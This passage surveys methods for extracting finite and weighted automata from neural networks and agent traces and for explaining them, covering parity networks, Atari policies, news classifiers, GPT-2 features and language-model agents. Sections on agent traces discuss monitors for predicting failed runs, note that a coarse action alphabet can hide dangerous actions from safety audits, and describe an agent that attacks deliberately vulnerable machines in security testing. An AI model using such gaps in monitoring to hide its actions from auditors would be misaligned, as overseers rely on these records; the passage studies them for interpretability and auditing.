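The evidence for discrete states is stronger in a recurrent network that learns the odd-or-even rule. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained such a network on strings of 0s and 1s to say whether the number of 1s was odd. The training strings had at most ten symbols, but the network also answered correctly for strings of up to 10,000.

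To see how this happened, they extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. Two strings shared a state if they led to the same hidden activations and had separate states otherwise. At first the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs. It then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorizing the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton had finitely many states and every arrow led to one of them, the error fell for strings of all lengths at the same time.

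Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by how training adjusts a network. Suppose two strings should have the same answer whatever follows them, and the network already gets the first one right. If their hidden activations are close together, moving the second string's activations towards the first's reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs that merged did agree on every later answer. They also predict that merging needs enough training data and small enough initial weights, and in their experiments they found a sharp boundary between networks that memorized and those that generalized.

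This automaton explains more than the network's outputs. In a recurrent network, an earlier symbol can affect later processing only through the hidden activations. If two strings lead to the same activations, the network must treat whatever follows them identically. The automaton's states and arrows are therefore the network's own, unlike those of an automaton built only to match its outputs.

The final automaton had many more than two states, because not all equivalent states had merged. A standard algorithm reduced it to the two-state machine for "even" and "odd". The smaller machine describes the rule better, but it doesn't show that the network stores "odd" in several ways. Angluin's L\* would return the two-state machine directly, so a reader would never see the redundant states or the tree that came before them.

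Van Rossem and Saxe found similar merging when they trained recurrent networks on randomly generated automata. They did not find it in the hidden activations of a transformer that learned subtraction with remainders, although its attention patterns split and then merged. Van Rossem and Saxe also warn that an automaton may not fully describe a recurrent network when the data are more complex or continuous.

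### What an intervention has to show

An intervention needs a map of which activations stand for which state, and a flexible enough map can make almost any theory look right. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions one can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. With non-linear maps, interventions on networks with random weights changed the output as predicted more than 80% of the time. Those networks had learned nothing, so the successful predictions must have come from the map. Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, but it can miss states that a network stores non-linearly.

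To test an extracted weighted automaton fairly, an experimenter could fit a linear map between activations and forward vectors on one set of strings, then keep the map fixed. On new strings, the experimenter would shift the activations after one prefix by the amount that should turn its forward vector into that of another prefix, then check whether the network's probabilities for the next symbol and several later symbols change as the automaton predicts. Repeating the test on an untrained network, and with shifts of the same size in random directions, would show how much of any success comes from the map or from simply disturbing the network.

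In a transformer, the predictions for later symbols matter most, because the model can still attend to the original prefix. If its predictions soon return to what they were before the shift, it is recomputing the state from the earlier symbols rather than carrying it forward as the automaton does.

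## What have extracted automata revealed about systems trained for practical tasks?

An extracted automaton can be useful if it leads researchers to something they can check on the network itself, even when nobody has tested whether the network uses the automaton's states. Researchers have extracted automata from email checkers, game-playing systems, news classifiers and, in 2026, the records of language-model agents. None of these studies reports a test with readers other than the researchers, so they show only what specialists learned from automata they had extracted themselves.

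### Mistakes in networks with perfect test scores

When the equivalence test for L\* finds a string that the automaton and the network classify differently, the network is sometimes wrong. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize simple email addresses, such as 0@m.com. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Yet the equivalence test found that the network wrongly accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. It found each of these errors in less than four seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. For four other strings they classified differently, the network was right and the automaton was wrong.

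After about three minutes of extraction, the automaton had 134 states and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, so it was useless as a description of the network. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent. The three errors are still real, because anyone can confirm them by running the network. The network's perfect test score was weak evidence about other strings, because the test strings came from the same source as the training strings.

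One of their networks for balanced parentheses also classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. This time the extracted automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of those strings and came close to the intended rule. The search still found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, which random sampling had missed. Weiss and colleagues report that they often found simple mistakes like these in networks that scored perfectly on large test sets.

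### Game players that seemed to watch the screen

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted automata from recurrent networks that play Atari video games. At each step, the network receives the screen and chooses a move. The researchers inserted small networks that round the hidden state and the information from the screen to lists of −1s, 0s and 1s. Each list that came up during play became a state or an input symbol of a Moore machine, whose states are labelled with moves. A standard algorithm then merged states to get the smallest machine. The ranges in the table cover four settings for the rounding:

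| Game | States before merging | States after | Machine's score | Network's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 97–100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 377–423 | 773 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,820 |

Equal scores are a looser test than fidelity, since two players can get the same score with different moves. The machine scores low in Breakout because it never presses the fire button after clearing the first board, which the player must do to continue. The rounding had already lost the information needed at this rare moment, so the machine scored just as badly before any states were merged.

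Koul and colleagues inferred how each network plays from its extracted machine. In the smallest Pong machine, each screen symbol leads to the same state whatever the current state, so the network seemed to react to the screen without using memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one screen symbol, so their moves do not depend on the screen. The Freeway machine moves up at every step. Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders seemed to need both memory and the screen. The researchers did not try to work out what individual states meant.

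In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging states had made some of these machines misleading. Merging preserves the machine's moves during recorded play, but it can join unrelated moments of the game. It can also make a machine look as if it responds to the screen when it only follows one fixed sequence.

Suppose a machine plays up, down, up, up, down, and a different screen appears at each step. The original machine has five states in a row:

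up → (screen 1) → down → (screen 2) → up → (screen 3) → up → (screen 4) → down

No screen appears twice, so the algorithm can merge all the "up" states and all the "down" states without creating a contradiction. In the merged machine, "up" leads to "down" on screens 1 and 4 but leads back to itself on screen 3. The screens only mark which step of the sequence the player has reached, but a reader would naturally conclude from this machine that the player is watching the screen.

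This probably explains the earlier reading of Pong. Before merging, one of the machines that Koul and colleagues extracted had 373 states and 372 screen symbols, so nearly every step had its own symbol. A rule that assigns a move to each symbol could reproduce almost any sequence of moves without memory.

Danesh and colleagues therefore started again from unmerged machines, which they extracted for seven games and three control tasks. They simplified only the drawing, replacing each run of states that had no alternatives with a single arrow marked with the run's length, and combining parallel arrows into one. This left only the *decision points*, the states where the next step depends on what the machine observes.

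They then tested whether the decisions mattered. At each decision point, they removed the branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score did not drop by more than a set amount, the branch stayed out. The table gives one of the two settings they tried for each task:

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States if merged instead |
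| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| SeaQuest | 2,244 | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 |

Boxing is the clearest case of merging being misleading. The original machine has no decision points, but all 14 states of the merged machine are decision points. A machine with 630 states and five decision points can be easier to understand than a tangled machine with four states, so the number of states is a poor measure of interpretability.

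In Pong, the simplified drawing has one decision point, at the start of each round, with three loops leading from it. Removing all the loops but one left the score at its maximum of 21, so the choice between them wasn't needed to achieve that score. An attribution method highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles as the pixels that determined the choice between two of the loops. This looks like sensible play, but the screens leading to the two loops were almost identical, and the ball's starting position differed very slightly between odd and even rounds.

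All seven game machines could be pruned to a fixed sequence of moves without losing points, and the same was true of networks trained with a second algorithm. So the machines could play Pong, Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders equally well without reacting to the screen. The result agreed with the earlier reading of Bowling. These machines were new, so the result corrects how such machines are read but does not prove that the original networks played this way.

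The games were also deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves always produces the same screens and is enough to repeat a game. The pruning test shows that the score doesn't depend on the screen in that setting, but it doesn't show that the network would ignore the ball if someone moved it. When Danesh and colleagues tried games with some randomness, different rounds of play produced mostly different states, and the machines were hard to analyse.

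The control tasks did include randomness. In CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Pruning left four states and two decision points. The machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the pole's velocity and angle trigger a push to the left. This strategy is easy to read, and the machine still scores 500, as it did before pruning. In Lunar Lander, the player lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. Pruning left 230 decision points, and the researchers could not describe the machine concisely. Merging states instead of pruning gave 19 states but cut the score from 205 to 147.

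### Forty states and 20,317 words

A text classifier has to handle thousands of words, compared with the handful of moves available to a game player. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted weighted automata from two recurrent networks. One network sorts news headlines into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and the other sorts Wikipedia comments into toxic and non-toxic with 90% accuracy.

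They clustered the networks' outputs after each word, using 40 clusters for the headlines and 20 for the comments. Each cluster became a state, which is easy to interpret because it stands for an average set of topic probabilities, such as "probably sport, possibly entertainment". The transitions are harder to interpret because every word has its own transition matrix, with 1,600 weights for 40 states. The headlines contain 20,317 different words, so their automaton has about 32.5 million weights.

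There is also far too little data to estimate them. The headlines have 205,927 words in total, counting repeats. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. With N words in total and m different ones, the word in the middle of the frequency ranking then occurs about this many times:

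2N / (m × ln m) = 411,854 / (20,317 × 9.92) ≈ 2

About half of the matrices are based on two or fewer observed transitions, which can fill at most two of a matrix's 40 rows. The matrices have 812,680 rows in total, and about three quarters of these would be empty even if every word in the headlines had filled a different row.

Wei and colleagues fill an empty row with a mixture of two guesses. One is that the word has the same effect as it had in other states, with more weight on states whose outputs are similar. The other is that the word changes nothing. In their worked example, there are three states and a word that never occurs in state 3:

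- In state 1, the word left the state unchanged once and led to state 2 three times, so the counts are [1, 3, 0].
- In state 2, it led to state 1 once and left the state unchanged once, so the counts are [1, 1, 0].
- State 3 is closer to state 1, so the counts from state 1 get double weight. The total is [3, 7, 0], or [0.3, 0.7, 0] as probabilities.
- Giving half the weight to this guess and half to staying in state 3 makes the filled row [0.15, 0.35, 0.5].

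In the experiment that compared ways of filling rows, filled rows put 70% of their weight on staying in the same state, instead of half. The researchers then made every word more likely to leave the state unchanged, to help the automaton retain earlier context. With the setting they used for the headlines, this raises the weight on staying in the same state to at least 82% in a filled row. Most of the automaton's rules for a rare word therefore amount to an assumption that the word has little effect.

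The next table gives the share of test texts that the automaton and the network label the same way. Each of the last two rows adds a step to the one above it.

| Treatment of empty rows | Headlines | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Equal chance of every state | 60% | 86% |
| Filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| … with extra weight on staying put | 82% | 92% |
| … and with altered copies of the training texts | 84% | 94% |

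If a row is left at zero, all the weight in that state disappears when the word comes up, and the automaton often ends with nothing to base a label on. The increase from 26% to 80% therefore comes from rules that nobody saw the network follow. These guesses work well enough on average to predict labels, but they are weaker as explanations. If an automaton's path suggests that a certain word moved a headline from business to sport, and the rule for that step is a filled row, the explanation is a guess about the network. Researchers could check it by running the network on a text that leads to the same state and then adding the word. The last row of the table uses a broader version of this idea, in which the researchers replaced some words with synonyms and recorded what the network did.

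Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people would struggle to grasp the transition rules for such a large vocabulary. They instead write out each word's matrix as one long list of numbers and use it as a *word embedding*, a position in space that places words close together if they have similar effects on the network.

They also calculate an influence score, which is the average change each word makes to the probability of each topic. The most influential words for sport include "players", "lockout" and "coach", and those for business include "stocks", "dollar" and "mortgage". Such lists are easy to read and could reveal a problem. For world news, two of the top ten words are "gaddafi" and "mubarak", so the network may depend on names that were in the news around 2011. But scoring each word by itself leaves out word order, which is the main thing an automaton adds to a word list. Averaging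 the changes in the network's own output after each word would give a similar list without an automaton, and would be a useful comparison.

The embeddings also helped to find words that are similar in general use but affect the network differently. The network put "exercise helps her age swimmingly" under health with a probability of 98.9%. Changing "exercise" to "sports" made it choose sport with a probability of 92.7%. Replacing the most influential word of a headline in this way changed the label to a wrong one 34% of the time, compared with 17% for synonyms from a standard embedding. A looser definition of similarity raised the rate to 44%, but the changed headlines differed more in meaning from the originals. Some of these errors are debatable, since a headline that begins with "sports" may well belong under sport.

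### Rules from inside a language model

Language models have even larger vocabularies, often 50,000 tokens or more. With 40 states and one matrix per token, a 50,000-token vocabulary would require 80 million weights. Weiss and colleagues also warn that the analogy between network and automaton no longer holds when someone applies their 2019 query method to a transformer.

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used rules instead of states to describe GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The rules predict when a *feature*, a pattern in the model's activations, is active. One feature in the first layer is mostly explained by a single rule: the text contains "If" and the current word is "then". About 100 rules of this kind describe most features well, though the fit is worse in later layers. In other rules, an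 earlier word suppresses a feature. People who look only at texts that activate the feature would easily miss these rules.

At a hundred rules per feature, a description of a model with thousands of features would be long. But people can read each rule by itself, while a weight in an automaton may mean little without the rest of the automaton.

### Language-model agents

Automata extracted from agents' behaviour are much smaller, because researchers first choose a small alphabet. An agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching files or editing code. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) used records of agents from 12 public datasets, covering software repair, web browsing, customer service and other work. They replaced every message with its type, such as "search" or "edit", which gave an alphabet of 6 to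 42 types, depending on the dataset.

Their automata have between 7 and 43 states, one for each type of action plus a start state. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs the code, the automaton has a loop between "search" and "edit" and an arrow from "search" to "execute". Each state records the last action, so the states need no interpretation. The automata are small because of the chosen alphabet, so their size is weak evidence of how complicated the agent is.

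The automaton for SWE-agent, which repairs software, has 25 states and 51 transitions. That is about the size of the smallest and sparsest networks in the path-finding experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, so people could probably follow a drawing of it.

Cho and colleagues measure the match by *replay fitness*, the share of steps in new records for which the automaton has an arrow. It is at least 0.997 on every dataset. The automata also reject at least 99.9% of records whose actions have been shuffled, on the datasets tested. But their predictions of the next action are practically identical to those of a model that uses only the last action. For SWE-agent, they leave about 1.07 bits of uncertainty about the next action, while a model that uses several previous actions leaves 0.69, so the automaton omits some of what determines the agent's next action.

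The main practical result is a classifier trained to predict failed runs from statistics for each state, such as how often a run visited it and how many errors occurred there. On one set of customer-service tasks, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. For SWE-agent the figure was 80%, compared with 72% for simpler statistics that ignore the states. These predictions come from the classifier, so a person could not read them from the diagram. A simpler monitor, with two rules for stopping SWE-agent early, scored 0.904 on one standard measure. That is slightly worse than the 0.914 for flagging every run as a failure, which scored high because 84% of the runs failed.

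Cho and colleagues also built one automaton from the runs of four language models on the customer-service tasks. It had a transition for every step that any of the models took, which they see as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape behaviour more than the choice of model does. This is weak evidence, because an automaton built from all four models' runs would contain nearly all of their steps anyway. Stronger evidence is that automata built separately for each model shared most of their transitions. But failure predictors trained on one model worked less well on the others, with an average score of 0.79 instead of 0.88.

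The choice of alphabet hides differences that matter for safety auditing. Deleting a harmless temporary file and deleting a customer's records could both count as "execute". The method also drops most transitions that occurred only once, and these might include a dangerous action.

The study does include a reader of sorts, although not a human one. The researchers gave a language model part of a customer-service record and asked it to predict the next action, with different descriptions of the 19-state automaton:

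| Information given | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| The record only | 27.6% |
| Current state, its transitions and the full automaton | 52.2% |
| Probabilities and likely continuations from the current state | 65.1% |

The full automaton made the task harder even at 19 states. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because Cho and colleagues used this dataset to choose the best format. People may also react differently from a language model.

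In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain full control of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. They recorded 20 runs on each machine. A language model chose the alphabet by sorting the agent's actions and their results into categories. An algorithm then merged states that led to similar futures, which gave a *Markov chain*, a state machine with a probability on every arrow. The same type of action can appear in several states, so the number of states is not fixed in advance.

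On one of the machines, the chain shows that the agent often wasted effort. After it found the weakness it needed, it finished immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. It also tended to produce malformed commands after one kind of step. These patterns would be hard to spot in the raw records. The percentages are rough because they come from 20 runs.

To test whether the chains contain useful information, the researchers used them to help smaller language models. A 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1 of 60 attempts without help. It succeeded in 13 with a written guide based on the chain, and in 23 when it received one suggestion at a time, chosen according to its current state. As in the customer-service experiment, information about the current state was more useful than a description of the whole. The tests did not measure how accurately the chains predict the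 agent's later runs.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention two similar projects, ProbGuard and Trace2Chain, which build Markov chains to monitor agents and measure their reliability. Both start from predefined states, whereas ATLAS infers its states from the records.

Some of the ATLAS chains were too large to explain easily, so the researchers made smaller versions. For one machine, they kept only the shortest paths to success, which reduced 57 states to 7 and showed that reading the history of earlier commands was the crucial step. For another, they kept the most likely arrows, removed states that could not lead to success and merged states that could reach one another. This reduced 41 states to 7, but a file that the agent had to read ended up in a merged group of 11 states, most of which were routine exploration. Both methods discard behaviour that never leads to success, so the small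 versions can't explain why a run failed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues plan user studies to test whether the models help people understand what makes an agent succeed or fail.

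## How can an automaton too large to read still be explained?

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues made their largest chains readable by throwing most of the states away. Another option is to keep the whole automaton and have a program answer questions about it. The reader then only has to understand the answers, which can be far smaller than the machine. Different questions serve different reading tasks:

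| Method | Question | Reading task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abductive explanation | Which symbols guarantee this result? | Explaining one string |
| Contrastive explanation | Which symbols would have to change to alter it? | Predicting the effect of a change to the string |
| Shapley values | How much did each symbol add to the weight? | Explaining one string |
| Model checking | Does a stated property hold for every string? | Learning one fact about the whole function |
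| Grouping | Which states belong together? | Saying what states stand for |

### Symbols that guarantee a result

Instead of tracing a path, Cuartas Granada and colleagues explain a decision by pointing to symbols in the string. They define two kinds of explanation for an automaton that accepts or rejects:

- An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of positions whose symbols guarantee the result. Every string of the same length with the same symbols in those positions gets the same result.
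- A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of positions where changes can alter the result while all the other symbols stay the same.

In the main example, a deterministic automaton over the 26 letters rejects accc. The only four-letter strings it accepts are abcd, bccc, bcda, and ab followed by any letter from c to z and then e.

The rejection has two abductive explanations. One is {1, 2}, because no accepted string begins with ac. The other is {1, 4}, because no accepted four-letter string begins with a and ends with c. It also has two contrastive explanations. One is {1}, because changing the first letter to b gives bccc, which is accepted. The other is {2, 4}, because changing those letters to b and d gives abcd, which is accepted, while changing only one of them always leaves the string rejected.

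Each abductive explanation shares at least one position with each contrastive one. Otherwise, someone could change the result without changing the symbols that guarantee it. Either kind of explanation can be computed from the other, because the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. This relationship is called *hitting-set duality*. In the example, a set needs position 1 to overlap {1}, and either 2 or 4 to overlap {2, 4}.

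Cuartas Granada and colleagues summarize all the explanations with *formal feature attribution*, which scores each position by the share of abductive explanations that include it. The four positions in accc score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

### How a program finds the explanations

To find one abductive explanation, the program starts with every position fixed and tries to free them one by one. If the automaton still rejects every matching string, the position stays free. Otherwise the program fixes it again. A question mark below stands for any letter:

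| Position tried | Matching strings | Does the automaton accept any? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ?ccc | Yes, bccc | Keep 1 |
| 2 | a?cc | No | Free 2 |
| 3 | a??c | No | Free 3 |
| 4 | a??? | Yes, abcd | Keep 4 |

The result is {1, 4}. Working from right to left gives {1, 2}, so when a user sees only one explanation, which one they see depends on an arbitrary order.

The program can test all the matching strings together, instead of one at a time, by recording which states they could have reached after each position. For an automaton with m states and an alphabet Σ, one such check on a string of n symbols takes at most about |Σ|mn steps. There are n checks, so the total is O(|Σ|mn²) steps. With 1,000 states, four symbols and a string of 100 symbols, that is about 40 million steps, which is little work for a computer.

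Finding every explanation takes longer. The program uses the duality to choose what to try next, as in this search for the contrastive explanations of accc:

1. Freeing no positions leaves accc itself, which the automaton rejects. The program shrinks the full set of fixed positions to the abductive explanation {1, 4}.
2. Every contrastive explanation must now include 1 or 4. The program tries {1} and finds bccc.
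3. It tries {4}, but the automaton rejects everything of the form acc?. Shrinking the fixed positions {1, 2, 3} gives the second abductive explanation, {1, 2}.
4. Any further contrastive explanation must overlap both {1, 4} and {1, 2} without containing position 1. The only minimal candidate is {2, 4}, which gives abcd.
5. No candidates remain, so both lists are complete.

### Short explanations from huge machines

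The rule "the n-th symbol from the end is a" needs a deterministic automaton with at least 2^n states. But for any string of at least n symbols, the decision has only one abductive explanation and one contrastive explanation, and both consist of just that position. For n = 20, the automaton has more than a million states, but each of these explanations is still one symbol long.

This is a strong argument for asking about individual decisions, but a short explanation may not reveal the rule. For the rule "the third symbol from the end is a", the explanation for abaab is position 3. This position is also third from the beginning, so a reader would need explanations for strings of other lengths to tell the two rules apart.

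Tracing a path can also mislead a reader about why an automaton accepts a string. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give an automaton that reaches a final state after the first two symbols of bbbbb and stays there. A reader would probably conclude that those two symbols explain the acceptance, but the third b is enough by itself, because the automaton accepts every five-symbol string with b in the middle.

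Abductive explanations can be short even when every contrastive explanation is long. Suppose an automaton accepts strings that contain ten a's in a row, and it rejects a string of 20 b's. Someone would have to change at least ten symbols to get the string accepted. But the b's in positions 10 and 20 already guarantee the rejection, because they leave no room for ten a's in a row. (The published proof uses positions 1 and 10, which do leave room at the end, but its conclusion is correct.)

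All of these explanations assume that the string's length is fixed. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also consider replacing each free symbol with any non-empty string. The automaton that rejects accc also rejects ceccd. If the length is fixed, the e in position 2 is enough to guarantee rejection. If free symbols can be replaced with longer strings, the e is no longer enough, because the automaton accepts abeeee. The explanation becomes {2, 3}, the letters ec, which no accepted string contains in that order. This explanation is longer, but the reader learns more about the rule from it.

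### Too many explanations to read

Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested how quickly their program could list every explanation, with a limit of 600 seconds per string. They used four kinds of automata:

- the 30,590-state machine for network signatures described earlier, with input strings of up to 2,557 symbols
- 64 generated automata that look for certain patterns in strings of 100 to 1,000 symbols
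- automata that look for known motifs in 810 DNA sequences, with an average length of 1,246
- automata for mazes of up to 50 by 50 cells, which reject paths that hit a wall or miss the exit

The program performed well on many of these, including the network signatures. It took about 20 seconds on average when it finished, but about 1,000 of the maze problems reached the time limit. Starting by finding every position where a single change alters the result often helped, especially for the network signatures, but it made no difference for the mazes.

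On average, a string had 50 abductive explanations of 11 symbols each and 255 contrastive explanations of 15 symbols each. Reading all the abductive explanations for one string would mean checking about 550 positions. When the program ran out of time on rejected strings in the generated set, it had already found an average of about 52,000 abductive explanations per string, far too many for anyone to read.

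For example, suppose an automaton accepts a string of 26 letters if the first two are ab, or the next two are cd, and so on up to yz, all in lower case. It rejects the alphabet in capitals. This rejection has 13 contrastive explanations, one for each pair, and 2^13 = 8,192 abductive explanations, because each of these has to keep one letter from every pair. Since either list determines the other, a program could show the reader the shorter one.

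Attribution scores avoid the long list of explanations but can understate a move's importance. In one maze, a rejected path of 13 moves has eight abductive explanations. Move 11 appears in five of them and gets the highest score, 0.625. Move 13 is an explanation by itself, so every successful repair of the same length must change it. But it appears in only one of the eight, so it scores 0.125, the lowest of any move that appears in an explanation. A contrastive explanation is more useful for fixing the path, and the smallest one is {8, 11, 13}.

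The experiments measured speed, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues say that they did not test how meaningful the explanations are to people. It would be useful to know whether someone who has seen a few explanations can predict the automaton's decision on a new string.

### When a string has many paths or a weight

Non-determinism makes some decisions harder to explain than others. For a rejected string, the program can follow all matching strings together and check that no path ends in a final state. For an accepted string, it has to confirm that every matching string has at least one accepting path. This may require the subset construction, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that finding even one explanation is PSPACE-hard when the rule is a regular expression and free symbols can be replaced by strings of any length. The same applies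 to non-deterministic automata, because converting a regular expression into one is easy. Their automaton for network signatures was non-deterministic, so the complexity formula above does not cover it, but its good performance is encouraging.

A weighted automaton has no "accept" or "reject" to explain, and almost any change to a string changes its weight. In the two-state example by Eyraud and Ayache, the strings of two symbols have these weights:

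| String | aa | ab | ba | bb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 3/96 | 5/96 | 2/96 | 2/96 |

Only ab has weight 5/96, so an abductive explanation of that exact value must include both symbols. The user can get a more useful explanation by asking why the weight is at least some threshold. For "at least 3/96", the a in position 1 is enough. For "at least 4/96", both symbols are necessary. The explanation therefore depends on a threshold that the user has to choose and justify.

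In a deterministic automaton with non-negative weights, a program can check such a threshold by finding the matching string whose path has the lowest weight. This doesn't work in a non-deterministic automaton, because a string's weight there is a sum over many paths.

### Shapley values for weighted automata

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a number among the symbols without any threshold. Imagine hiding every symbol of ab behind a random one, then revealing the real symbols one at a time. A symbol's Shapley value is the average change in the expected weight when it appears, over all orders of revealing them. If a and b are equally likely as replacements, the expected weight starts at 3/96, the average of the four weights above. In 96ths:

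| Order | Expected weight | Added by position 1 | Added by position 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, then 2 | 3 → 4 → 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, then 1 | 3 → 3.5 → 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The two values add up to 2/96, the difference between the weight of ab and the average.

The direct calculation needs the expected weight for every subset of revealed symbols, and d symbols have 2^d subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 symbols. For neural networks, computing exact values is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, according to *Verified SHAP* (2026).

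Weighted automata allow a shortcut, because a program can build another automaton that handles all the subsets together. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, proved this for strings in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, then compared three ways of replacing hidden symbols. The table combines the results of both papers and compares automata with recurrent networks that use ReLU and give yes-or-no answers:

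| Where replacements come from | Weighted automata | Recurrent networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Baseline*: one fixed reference string | Polynomial time | coNP-hard |
| *Interventional*: random strings, whatever the visible symbols are | Polynomial time, even for strings from a hidden Markov model | NP-hard, even with independent symbols |
| *Conditional*: random strings that agree with the visible symbols | Polynomial time if symbols are independent or depend only on the previous one; NP-hard for a finite dataset; #P-hard for a hidden Markov model | NP-hard, even with independent symbols |

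The choice of replacement affects the explanation as well as its computation. Position 2 gets all the credit for the weight of ab when the reference string is aa, because the first symbols are the same, but position 1 gets all of it when the reference is bb.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, showed that many parallel processors can compute interventional SHAP values very quickly for *tensor trains*. These resemble weighted automata for strings of a fixed length, with separate matrices for each position. The result also covers linear recurrent networks, but computing these values is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape.

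Shapley values are especially useful for automata with unreadable weights because they depend only on the function the automaton computes, so a change of basis doesn't affect them. For example, the three machines that count a's, including the one with weights −14, −25, 9 and 16, all give the same Shapley values. If hidden symbols are equally likely to be a or b, every a in a string has a value of 1/2 and every b has a value of −1/2. A reader who saw these values for a few strings could guess that the machine counts a's.

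Marzouk and de la Higuera note that researchers had proposed weighted automata as more transparent substitutes for networks without formally arguing that they are more transparent. Their result supplies such an argument, but it concerns what a computer can calculate about the automaton, not what a person can understand. The values are also exact only for the automaton, so if it imitates a network poorly on a given string, people may learn little about the network from them.

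The fast methods work only when the output being explained is the weight itself. For tree ensembles, exact interventional values take polynomial time when the output is the sum of the trees' predictions, but are hard to compute when it is a majority vote. A weighted automaton can compute such a sum, so explaining whether its weight passes a threshold can also be hard.

### Checking a stated property

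To answer questions about how the automaton behaves on all strings, a user can run a model checker, as in the work on learned software models that Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe. If a property fails for some string, the checker gives an example that a person can trace.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, combine model checking with extraction. Suppose a network should recognize valid XML documents. No finite automaton can describe all of XML, but one can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. The method tests each automaton that L\* proposes against this property:

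- If the automaton accepts a document that breaks the property, the method runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the method has found a real mistake. Otherwise, L\* uses the document to correct the automaton.
- If the automaton satisfies the property, the method compares it with the network on random strings. Any disagreement it finds goes back to L\*.

In the paper's experiments, this method found mistakes faster than random testing or extracting an automaton and then checking it. A loop in the automaton can also turn one mistake into a whole family of related mistakes, which gives the developer a better clue about what the network has learned wrongly. If the method finds no mistakes, the assurance is only statistical, because it depends on the random comparison.

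A counterexample still needs an explanation. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) extends abductive and contrastive explanations to systems that run forever. In its example, two users share a resource, and once user 1 makes a request, the system never again grants access to user 2. The checker finds a run in which both users keep making requests and user 2 never gets access. The minimal reason is a single event, user 1's first request.

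Sometimes no minimal set of events exists. If user 1 gets access infinitely often, any infinite set of that user's requests is enough to explain it, and removing one request still leaves enough. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow reasons that are properties, such as "user 1 makes infinitely many requests". They prove that there is always one most general such reason and that an automaton can express it. For a large system, that automaton may also be too large to read. The explanations in their tests had at most four states, but the systems were tiny.

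Non-determinism matters here in the same way as for single strings. It is easy to check whether a non-deterministic automaton accepts anything forbidden, since one path shows that it does, but it can be very hard to check whether it accepts everything it should.

Some questions about weighted automata have exact numerical answers. To find how often the two-state example generates a string with no a, a program can drop the matrix for a and add up the weights of all strings of b's:

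[1, 0] × (I − Mb)⁻¹ × [0, 1/4] = 1/8

Here I is the identity matrix, and the last factor is the column of end weights. So one string in eight contains no a, a global property that is hard to see from the drawing.

### Grouping states

A reader can learn what states stand for by sorting them into groups and interpreting each group. In the car-following automaton by Hammerschmidt and colleagues, the loop described earlier belongs to a group for short distances. Two other groups have similar loops for intermediate and long distances, and a state in a fourth group shows how drivers switch between them. A reader can start with these few kinds of driving and look at individual states later.

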